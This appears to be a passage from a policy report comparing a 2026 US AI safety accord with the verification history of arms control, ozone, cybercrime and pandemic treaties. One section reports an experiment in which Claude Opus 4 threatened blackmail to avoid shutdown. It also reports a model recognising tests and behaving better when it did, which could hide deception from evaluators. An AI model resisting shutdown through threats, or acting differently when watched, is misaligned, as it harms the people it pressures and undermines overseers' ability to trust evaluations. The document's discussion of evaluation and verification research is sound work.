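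President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord has four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team would check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls, and a committee of the company's board would receive the reports. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

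The third layer resembles the audit duty that a frontier safety agreement might contain, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. PYMNTS adds that companies need not publish the results and face no penalties. The signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* contrasts this with the one firm promise in the text, that the companies "will" meet regularly to establish standards. Those meetings might eventually produce the common tests that a treaty would need, and the text leaves open a later move into law.

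State laws have legal force but demand less access. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model's risks, but does not require them to use any. Amodei says the Californian and New York laws spare smaller companies, because provisions in both apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that this frees them from the burden, according to Lawfare. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor guide to danger, since a small company may train a capable model before it has many customers.

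In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants federal law to go further and lists five elements that AI safety legislation should contain: testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, risk assessments, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A country with such a law could promise outside access in a treaty and compel its companies to provide it. Under current American arrangements, the government would mostly have to ask companies for that access.

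### Why one state's result may not convince another

If the British institute tested an American model, found no serious danger and sent its conclusion to Beijing, Chinese officials might accept that the British were honest and still have good reasons to doubt the result.

In July 2025, AISI criticised the methods of many studies of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users or developers. It found that many relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one.

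Researchers who design such tests reply that extreme cases show what a model can do under particular conditions. That is a fair defence, but it means two institutes can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, if one searches hard for the worst possible behaviour and the other samples ordinary use. Politicians can exploit the difference. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited AISI's criticism as proof that the evaluations were designed to grab headlines.

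Two institutes can run the same test and get different results when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of 1,000, and each institute runs 500 sessions. Each has a 61% chance of seeing nothing (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), and the chance that exactly one of them sees the behaviour is about 48%. With 5,000 sessions each, the chance that a given institute misses it falls below 1%. An agreement on testing would therefore need to specify how many times evaluators run a test, as well as what they ask.

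More repetitions do not help if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed such awareness about 13% of the time, for example by telling evaluators that it thought they were testing it, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. If a model recognised 13% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, evaluators would still measure 87% of its normal rate of misbehaviour. If it silently recognised 90%, they would measure only a tenth of that rate. Evaluators cannot tell which case they face from how often the model says it is being tested.

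Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns associated with recognising a test. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested accounted for only part of its good results. Anthropic still could not rule out that this awareness had lowered the model's measured rate of deception. The case concerns a single model from 2025, but it bears directly on access, because a foreign institute limited to queries could not have repeated the experiment.

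The tested version may also differ from the one in use. METR's predecessor, part of the Alignment Research Center, examined an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a reliable judgment would have required experiments on the final model and fine-tuning by the evaluators. Slow reviews create a similar problem. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, after it had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

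A developer could give evaluators a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The code would not show which weights the developer's servers were running. Cryptographic proof of which model produced a reply could help evaluators check this, if it took much less computation. Filters and tools outside the weights can also change how dangerous a system is, so the parties would have to agree on which changes require a new test.

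Confidentiality is another difficulty, because the institute that runs a test may see internal records that it cannot share, so other states receive its conclusion without the evidence. They may also suspect the evaluator's motives. Chinese officials have reason to be wary of a review in which the NSA plays a central part, and American companies would be very unlikely to give their weights to a Chinese state institute. The two governments could compare testing practices in the new US–China dialogue on AI, but neither has to accept the other's results.

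The UN board describes a way for a state to run its own test without obtaining the model. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that both can inspect. The program then runs on the model and the evaluator's questions inside a chip with confidential computing, a hardware feature that shields data during processing. Each side learns the result but not the other's secret. The board warns that some states may be able to defeat this protection, and it suggests data centres that the parties build and guard jointly for the most sensitive work. Both options suit tests that a computer can run and score, but they would not let a foreign evaluator interview staff or read internal records, as METR does to check a company's account of its own safety work.

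## How did verification decide what went into arms control treaties?

An AI company that admits foreign evaluators risks showing them more than the agreed test requires. Governments had the same worry about foreign weapons inspectors during the Cold War, and it shaped what their treaties covered. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned only the tests they could detect without visiting each other's territory. In 1972 they banned biological weapons without providing for inspections, and postponed a ban on chemical weapons. Inspectors did check civil nuclear programmes, but until the 1990s they looked mainly at what governments had declared.

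### Underground tests and the 1963 test ban

Talks on ending nuclear tests began in 1955, a year after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The talks took eight years, mainly because the two sides could not agree on verification, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued in 1956 that a ban needed no inspectors because other countries would record any nuclear explosion. President Eisenhower replied that other countries could be sure of detecting only the largest explosions.

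How easily other countries could verify a nuclear test depended largely on where the bomb went off. An explosion in the air releases radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground explosion leaves most of the debris in the ground, and distant instruments mainly pick up seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries designed a monitoring network of 170 to 180 land stations and ten ships. They expected it to detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. But they concluded that instruments could not always distinguish a bomb from an earthquake, and that inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site.

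The dispute then turned to the number of visits. For years the standard American figure was 20 a year, because officials wanted to sample 20% of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. The figures below come from TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, President Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) and the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of American records.

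| Date | Visits a year the West wanted | Visits a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |
| July 1963 | No new figure | 0 |

If a government hid five bomb tests among 100 unidentified events and inspectors picked events at random, 20 visits would give them a 68% chance of reaching at least one test. Seven visits would give them a 31% chance, and three visits 14%. Real inspectors would have done better because they would have chosen the most suspicious events. The Kennedy administration thought eight to ten visits were enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspectors would work.

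That condition was hard to meet. In April 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the gap between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), also describes an impasse over procedure. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and expected the rest to follow easily, but Kennedy and Macmillan doubted they could agree on a number before settling how inspections would work. The two sides still disagreed about the inspectors' nationality, the size of the area they could search and which events justified a visit.

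A misunderstanding made things worse. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had discussed the number of inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. Dean said afterwards that he had mentioned eight to ten, but the Soviet side reported two to four. When Khrushchev wrote in December 1962 to accept this supposed offer, Kennedy had to tell him that the United States had not made it.

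Khrushchev also wanted to keep inspectors out altogether because, as he wrote in his memoirs, they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In public he called inspection a cover for spying. He had some basis for this suspicion, since Burr and Montford found that American officials also saw inspections as a way to open up Soviet society. Kennedy offered precautions against spying on the way to a site, but these could not stop inspectors from noticing Soviet weakness once they arrived.

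The 1963 test ban treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides trusted the detection systems they already had. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. The United States had proposed a ban limited in this way in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but the Soviet Union had turned it down. Khrushchev called for one on 2 July 1963. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled the text ten days later.

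Verification also led the treaty to ban peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for construction, in the three environments. The Anglo-American draft would have allowed them, but as the American official George Ball explained, nobody could easily distinguish them from weapons tests without extra controls. The Americans gave up their exception in return for Soviet acceptance of a withdrawal clause.

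The limited ban also suited people who wanted to keep testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff believed tests were essential to American superiority, and in August 1963 the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing larger underground tests. Burr and Montford credit the treaty with ending the superpowers' atmospheric tests, a major gain for public health, but add that it made underground testing routine. France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

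In 1988 six countries proposed amending the treaty to cover underground tests. The United States opposed this and made clear at a conference in January 1991 that it would block any amendment. Diplomats completed a separate comprehensive ban in 1996, 33 years after the first treaty. The ban cannot enter into force without the United States, which had not ratified it when Burr and Montford wrote in 2003.

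### Why Britain separated biological from chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their production. Many states also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which in effect reduced the protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first, according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. After the Second World War, negotiators tried for years to eliminate both kinds of weapon together and failed.

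In August 1968 Britain proposed dealing with chemical and biological weapons separately. Its working paper, which appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969), gives two reasons for postponing action on chemical weapons. States disagreed over whether the 1925 ban covered non-lethal agents such as tear gas, which police forces used. Armies had also already used chemical weapons on a large scale, so some governments felt they had to be ready to use them again. Biological warfare had never become an established practice, and people found it even more abhorrent.

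Britain wrote that verification, in the usual sense, "is not possible in either the chemical or the microbiological field", and did not claim that a biological ban would be easier to verify. Doctors and vets need many of the organisms that an army could use as weapons, and a makeshift laboratory can grow them quickly and cheaply. Britain therefore saw a choice between a ban without proper verification and no ban at all. It suggested that UN experts might investigate complaints and that parties should have to cooperate with them, and it wanted health authorities to have access to suspicious research.

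The Soviet Union objected to a separate biological treaty, warning that it might intensify the chemical arms race, and in September 1969 presented a draft covering both chemical and biological weapons. The United States supported Britain, arguing that many countries kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them and would not give them up without reliable assurance that everyone else had done the same. This account comes from the negotiating history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*.

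In November 1969 President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological warfare and restricted the American programme to defence. He ordered plans to dispose of existing stocks, without waiting for a treaty. For chemical weapons, he renounced only the first use of lethal and incapacitating agents.

Moscow reversed its position on 30 March 1971 and submitted a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins (poisons that organisms produce). The department's historians give no reason for the change. According to Hansard's *Treaty on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, Joseph Godber, a British minister, told Parliament that the Soviet government was now ready to negotiate on the basis Britain had advocated since 1968. But Moscow would support a ban only if it had no verification provisions. In August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts, and states began signing the convention on 10 April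 1972.

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and it gave them nine months to destroy any they had. It provides for no inspections, creates no agency, and omits even the panel of experts that the British paper proposed. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. But the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any investigation, including one into its own conduct. France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the convention, partly because it considered the controls inadequate. China called the treaty a "sham" and complained that it left out chemical weapons.

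In Article IX the parties promised to continue negotiating in good faith towards an "early agreement" on chemical weapons. The article set no deadline for the negotiations, although a review conference had to consider their progress. The talks took about twenty years (Walker, 2022, *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*), and states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. By then Moscow had become much more willing to admit foreign inspectors.

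Under the chemical convention, states must declare their stocks and production sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects them and visits ordinary chemical plants. In 2023 it confirmed that states had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. But investigators found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013. Inspectors could verify that a declared stock had been destroyed much more easily than they could establish that the declaration was complete.

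The biological ban fared worse. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1975 but kept its biological weapons programme, which "supposedly" closed in 1992, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Several states had regretted the lack of verification as soon as the talks ended in September 1971, according to The Trench's *Introduction to Historical Notes, Issue #3*. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year about their permitted biological work, and in 1992 government experts began studying possible verification measures.

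In 1994 a special conference authorised negotiations on a binding instrument to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, but the attempt failed in 2001 (Dando and Whitby, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, 2025). A working group set up in 2022 took up the subject again to prepare decisions for the tenth review conference, according to Pugwash's *Marking 50 years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). The convention had 189 parties by May 2025, but it still has no inspectors more than fifty years after it was signed.

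Verification is technically difficult partly because a limit on quantities means little for organisms that multiply. Bacteria that double every half hour increase about 4,000-fold in six hours, so a laboratory could hold a permitted amount in the morning and a dangerous one by the afternoon. Opponents of a verification system argue that it could never establish compliance with certainty and would create a false sense of security. BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* replies that the same is true of almost every verification system. That answers the demand for certainty, but supporters still have to show that inspections would catch enough cheating to be worth their cost.

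### What Iraq hid from nuclear inspectors

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a common model for proposed AI oversight bodies. The IAEA works under several texts that states adopted over four decades. Its Statute, in force since 1957, created the agency and allowed it to inspect nuclear projects under agreements with states. Mayhew (2023) explains that the early rules applied to particular items and were meant to stop a state from misusing equipment or material it had received from abroad. They did not cover what the state built for itself.

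The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 closed that gap for most countries. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The treaty contains no inspection procedures. Each state agrees on those with the IAEA in a separate safeguards agreement, which follows a model from the early 1970s.

Safeguards resemble an audit. Suppose a plant declares 100 kilograms of nuclear material at the start of the year, receives 20 and ships out 30. Inspectors should find 90 kilograms, and if they measure only 85, the operator has to explain the missing five. Inspectors can detect diversion from a declared plant this way, but not a second plant that the state never declared, because that plant appears nowhere in the accounts. A register of AI chips that relied only on national declarations would have the same weakness.

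The safeguards agreements covered all nuclear material in a country, but governments generally believed that the IAEA could check only what a state declared. Inspections were limited partly because West Germany, Japan and other countries with large civil nuclear industries had wanted limits. They wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid heavier costs than their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states, where the NPT did not require inspections.

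After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors uncovered a large nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, a party to the NPT. Pre-war estimates had put Iraq at least four or five years away from having enough material for a bomb, but the programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected (Hirsch 2004). The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* reports that some of the secret work had gone on in buildings next to ones that the IAEA was inspecting. The IAEA therefore needed information about the rest of the site and the right to go there, not only better inspections of the declared buildings.

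The IAEA's member states spent about five years revising its safeguards system, according to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*. Existing safeguards agreements allowed some of the new measures, but the agency needed new legal authority for others, as the IAEA explains. Those others went into the Model Additional Protocol, which some 70 states helped to negotiate and the agency's board approved in May 1997. States that accept the protocol must report more about their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places. The board had also endorsed environmental sampling, in which inspectors test dust or other samples for traces of undeclared nuclear work. Without the protocol, the agency's ability to detect such work is limited, according to *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, published by Australia's foreign ministry.

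Because the new duties went beyond the old agreements, each state had to accept them separately. By October 2017, twenty years after the model text, 148 countries had signed an additional protocol and 129 had one in force, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Brazil has long refused to sign one until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament, and Egypt has long refused while Israel remains outside the NPT. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol for a time, but did not ratify it. A state with a secret programme has the strongest reason to refuse, but refusal is weak evidence of such a programme because other states refuse for political reasons.

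### Do negotiators include what they can verify?

| First agreement | What it left out | Who wanted that, and the reason | Sequel | Did the sequel work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Underground tests | The US and UK proposed it and the USSR later agreed; they had no deal on inspections | Comprehensive ban, 1996 (33 years) | US ratification still missing in 2003 |
| Biological convention, 1972 | Chemical weapons | UK and US; states valued them as a deterrent | Chemical convention, 1993 (21 years) | Largely for declared stocks; Syria cheated |
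| Biological convention, 1972 | Inspections | USSR opposed them; UK thought verification impossible | None; talks failed in 2001 | No |
| NPT safeguards, early 1970s | Regular searches for undeclared sites | Industrial states; trade secrets and cost | Additional Protocol, 1997 (about 25 years) | Only where states accept it |

The test ban is the clearest case of verification deciding what a treaty covered. Its negotiators banned the tests they could monitor from a distance and left out underground tests, which would have required on-site inspections. Even there, the limits of verification were partly political. American negotiators hardened their position in 1959 because new data suggested that underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than experts had thought. Burr and Montford report that this conclusion was wrong. The American military also wanted to continue underground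 testing, so better instruments alone might not have produced a complete ban.

The Biological Weapons Convention contradicts the claim. Britain thought neither a biological nor a chemical weapons ban could be verified, so verification cannot explain why it sought the biological ban first. The two bans differed in how much states would lose if others cheated. The United States had already given up biological weapons, and Britain said it had none. A secret foreign programme would still have been dangerous, but neither country was giving up a weapon it meant to keep. Governments still valued chemical weapons as a deterrent, so they demanded proof that others were complying before giving them up.

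A better rule is that states ask for more verification when cheating by others would harm them more. This explains what governments will sign, but their judgment can still be wrong. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme for years under a treaty that gave other states no right to inspect it. A combined treaty on biological and chemical weapons might eventually have brought inspections for both, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did for chemical weapons. But it might also have delayed the biological ban by twenty years, and Moscow might not have obeyed it any better.

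If the rule holds for AI, governments should demand stronger proof for limits on frontier training than for compute reports. A state could lose its lead if it stops a training run while its rival secretly continues. It loses less if it reports its chips honestly while its rival hides some, although the rival would then know more about the state's computing power than the state knows about the rival's.

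## Why have negotiators moved disputed subjects into protocols and annexes?

Negotiators can also fail to agree on part of a treaty for reasons that have little to do with verification. They may then drop that part, delay the whole treaty, or move it into a protocol or annex. Governments used protocols or annexes in this way for the ozone layer, cybercrime, conventional weapons and pandemics, for different reasons each time.

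### The ozone layer: two rival plans and too little evidence

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1981 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) decided to prepare a treaty, and government experts began drafting it in 1982.

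The evidence was still weak when the experts held their last meeting in January 1985. UNEP's executive director told them that measurements had not yet shown a significant loss of ozone attributable to human activity, according to its *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985). Estimates of future losses fluctuated widely from year to year, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40*. But some new models suggested that ozone could fall suddenly once chlorine reached a critical level. The American expert argued that waiting for certainty could allow irreversible damage. Another expert wanted more results from UNEP's scientific committee before governments regulated.

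Governments that accepted the need for controls on CFCs disagreed about their form. Six countries, represented by Canada, wanted each state to choose among four sets of controls with roughly equal effects. The European Economic Community (EEC) wanted a single rule for everyone, a cap on factories' capacity to produce CFCs.

The American expert objected that factories had so much spare capacity that the cap might take effect too late. A factory running at 60% of capacity, for example, could raise output by two-thirds before the cap limited it. The EEC replied that the six countries' plan amounted to little more than a ban on CFCs in spray cans. If sprays accounted for a quarter of CFC use, growth of 3% a year in other uses would cancel the effect of a ban in about ten years. UNEP's figures partly supported this objection. Since 1976, the use of the two main CFCs in sprays had fallen by 51%,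 while their other uses had grown by 56%.

Each plan also required relatively little change from its supporters. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays, and the EEC already had a capacity cap. Benedick (2005) writes in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that European companies wanted to protect their market share and put off the cost of switching to other chemicals. He was the chief American negotiator from 1985, so this is one side's account, but he also recalls finding an official EEC instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

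The experts sent both plans to a diplomatic conference in Vienna, which adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985 without including either. The convention requires its parties to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, but sets no limit on any chemical. Its more specific duties concern research and the exchange of information. An annex lists what the parties should share, including how much of the relevant chemicals they produce, could produce, import and export. If a state marks its figures as confidential, the body that receives them must combine them with others before passing them on, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985).

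The Vienna Convention is the closest of the four cases to a baseline agreement on compute, because governments agreed to exchange figures about an industry before they agreed to restrict it. But its reporting duty was weaker than a register of AI chips would need. Parties could take the cost of collecting information into account, and their national laws on trade secrets still applied.

In a resolution on the missing controls, the conference also asked interested parties to sponsor a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls. It asked UNEP to convene a new working group and authorised UNEP to hold a conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention had set no such date for a chemical weapons ban. Japan attached a declaration that governments should wait for further scientific results before deciding whether to continue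 work on a protocol.

### What changed between Vienna and Montreal

States met the target date and signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The Vienna Convention was not yet in force. It needed 20 ratifications, and UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) listed only seven by December 1986. It did not reach 20 until 1988, so its legal duties cannot explain the success at Montreal. The timetable and the joint studies probably helped more, and governments could have arranged both without a treaty.

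The science improved, though less than popular accounts suggest. About 150 scientists from several countries produced a three-volume assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which gave the negotiators a common body of data. In May 1985 British researchers reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. A United Nations handbook (2018) lists this "ozone hole" among the discoveries that led to both treaties, but the researchers published after the Vienna conference. According to Benedick, most scientists still considered the hole an anomaly during the Montreal talks because it did not fit their models. A scientific panel did not establish that CFCs were responsible until March 1988, six months after states had signed the protocol.

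American industry changed its position in 1986. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, announced that it would support international limits on the growth of emissions. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont had spent some $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s and resumed it in 1986. Many observers suspected that DuPont wanted regulation to create a market for its new chemicals. In September an alliance of about 500 American producers and users also accepted international controls, but Atochem held out until the end of the negotiations.

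The proposals also moved closer together. In December 1986 the United States proposed freezing CFC use at about its current level and then cutting it in stages, perhaps by 95%. The EEC was now willing to consider a limit on what factories actually produced, possibly at the 1986 level. The American plan measured each country's use as follows:

adjusted production = production + imports − exports − amount destroyed

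A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10, exported 30 and destroyed 5 would be responsible for 75 tonnes. This formula addressed the objection that a limit on production alone ignored trade, and its figures were easier to collect than data on emissions from millions of refrigerators.

The final protocol limited both production and consumption. It required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years. It needed ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and it entered into force in January 1989. *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (Gallagher, 1992) describes how 60 countries met in London in June 1990 and tightened the controls.

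A state cannot join the Montreal Protocol unless it is also a party to the Vienna Convention, and a state that leaves the convention automatically leaves the protocol. Only parties to the protocol make decisions about it. A state may belong to the convention alone, as China did from 1989 until 1991, when it joined the protocol after the London meeting had created a fund to help developing countries pay to comply. Every member state of the United Nations now belongs to both.

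The American delegate said in 1986 that he regretted the failure to agree on controls at Vienna. The delay allowed another two and a half years of unrestricted emissions, and CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades. But either plan from January 1985 would have been much weaker than the controls that states accepted at Montreal. A weak protocol might have been strengthened later, as the Montreal Protocol was, or it might have given governments an excuse to stop. The delay was probably justified here because scientists and companies learned things relevant to the dispute in that time.

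### Cybercrime: keeping the United States in the main treaty

More research would not have settled the main dispute over the Convention on Cybercrime. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that later produced a treaty on AI, opened the convention for signature in Budapest in November 2001. The United States, Canada and Japan had helped draft it. Parties must criminalise hacking, computer fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. They must also help one another obtain electronic evidence, for example by ordering a company to preserve data that it might otherwise delete.

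Many delegations wanted the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime to cover racist propaganda online. According to the convention's explanatory report, others raised strong concerns about freedom of expression, and the drafting committee could not reach consensus. The United States had particular difficulty because its constitution protects much racist speech that European countries punish. The committee recommended a separate protocol, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in January 2003.

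The protocol requires its parties to criminalise racist threats and insults, the denial of genocide, and the distribution of racist and xenophobic material through computer systems. Even the states that wanted the protocol disagreed on parts of it, so its drafters let a party exclude some of these offences, including genocide denial, by entering a reservation.

A state can join the protocol only if it has joined the convention, but it can join the convention alone. The United States ratified the convention in 2006 and has never signed the protocol. Japan and Australia have also joined only the convention. By 2025 the convention had about 80 parties, and fewer than half of them had joined the protocol. The convention entered into force in July 2004 and the protocol in March 2006, so the states that agreed on hacking and evidence did not have to wait for the others.

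American participation was especially valuable because American companies hold so much of the evidence that foreign police need. A single treaty that also covered racist speech might have kept the United States out or forced it to seek a broad reservation. But the separate protocol mainly binds states that were already willing to punish such speech. A website that breaks German law may operate from a server in the United States, where much of the same material is legal and the protocol does not apply.

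A protocol on frontier AI safety could have the same weakness. If dozens of countries without frontier developers joined it but the United States and China did not, it would cover few of the models that matter most. Separation would still have kept those two countries in a baseline agreement, where their compute reports also matter most. Whether they might join the protocol later would depend on why they had refused. Better evaluation methods could answer doubts about the tests, but would not help much if a government refused to let foreigners examine its companies' models under any circumstances.

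### Conventional weapons: choose at least two protocols

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons puts almost all of its substantive rules in protocols. The main text deals with matters such as membership and amendment. The first of the three original protocols bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, the second restricts mines and booby traps, and the third restricts incendiary weapons such as napalm.

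Armies differed over which of these weapons they wanted to keep, so a treaty that imposed all three protocols would have put off states that objected to only one. A state must therefore accept at least two protocols when it joins, but it can choose which. With three protocols, a state could avoid the restriction it liked least, but it could not join by accepting none or only the easiest.

The United States used this option when it ratified the convention in 1995. It accepted the protocols on undetectable fragments and mines but wanted to study the military effects of the incendiary weapons protocol further. It accepted that one only in 2009, with a reservation that allows it to use incendiary weapons near civilians if it judges that other weapons would cause more harm. Most parties have accepted more than the minimum number of protocols.

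The choice did not delay any of the original rules. The convention and its first three protocols all entered into force in December 1983. Parties later added protocols on blinding lasers in 1995 and unexploded munitions in 2003, without requiring existing members to accept them. The minimum number of protocols a new member must accept stayed at two as the total rose from three to five, so a new member can now refuse three instead of one.

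The parties have also found it hard to agree on stricter rules because they decide by consensus. In 1996 they tightened the protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines outright. The following year, governments that wanted a complete ban negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside this system. The United States, Russia and China have not joined that convention.

A similar minimum would work badly for AI if there were only two protocols, one on compute reporting and one on frontier safety. Requiring both would leave states no choice, and requiring only one would let a state with frontier developers choose reporting and avoid outside testing. To offer a real choice, negotiators would have to divide frontier safety into several subjects, such as evaluation, security and incident reporting. They would then have to decide whether these subjects deserved equal weight, since a government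 may find it much easier to accept a duty to report incidents than to admit foreign evaluators.

### Pandemics: who benefits from shared pathogens?

In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which covers pandemic prevention, preparedness and response. The Assembly left one central subject, the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, to an annex that negotiators had yet to write.

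The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange. Countries that discover a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data so that scientists elsewhere could develop vaccines, tests and treatments. In return, countries would get fair access to those products. The main agreement already says that participating manufacturers should aim to give WHO access to 20% of what they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to establish who counts as a participant, what each participant must sign and how the exchange would work.

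The main disputes include contracts and access to genetic data. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. A company could then develop a vaccine from a sequence without WHO knowing whom to ask for a share. Developing countries would have supplied the data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccine. Supporters of easier access could argue that having to register and sign a contract first would delay researchers during an outbreak. The conflict is over who must give what to whom, so better knowledge of viruses would not resolve it.

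The Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, so no state can yet join any part of it. The annex will be part of the agreement, and a state that ratifies the agreement will accept both. Under the Vienna Convention, by contrast, states could join the main treaty while negotiations on CFC controls continued.

Negotiators missed the May 2026 Assembly deadline for the annex and asked for an extension until May 2027 or an earlier special session, according to *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access and Benefit* (Africa Global Village, 2026). A meeting in July also ended without consensus. In September, they discussed which pathogens the system should cover, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. They again failed to agree, but some delegations saw no reason to rush, according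 to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report from Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests.

WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that member states were still negotiating the annex on 13 November 2026, when they reaffirmed that they wanted to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly. Even if they do, two years will have passed between the adoption of the main text and the first signature. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

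The rule on signature helps explain why states could adopt a main text without agreeing on its most valuable exchange. Developing countries had reason to fear that wealthy countries would lose interest in the annex once the rest of the agreement was in force. The rule let them postpone the details without giving up their bargaining power, but it also delays less disputed duties, such as those on preventing outbreaks.

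The same problem could arise with compute reports. A country that hosts many chips but has no frontier developer might want something in return for reporting them, such as safety test results, warnings about dangerous models, or access to advanced chips. If negotiators left these benefits to an annex and barred countries from signing the agreement until the annex was complete, nobody would begin reporting in the meantime. If reporting began first, countries such as Hostland would have less to bargain with later.

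### How far do four cases support a general rule?

| Treaty | Can a state join the main text alone? | Time from the main text to the disputed part |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | Yes | 2½ years |
| Cybercrime convention | Yes | 14 months |
| Conventional weapons convention | No; it must accept at least two protocols | None for the original three |
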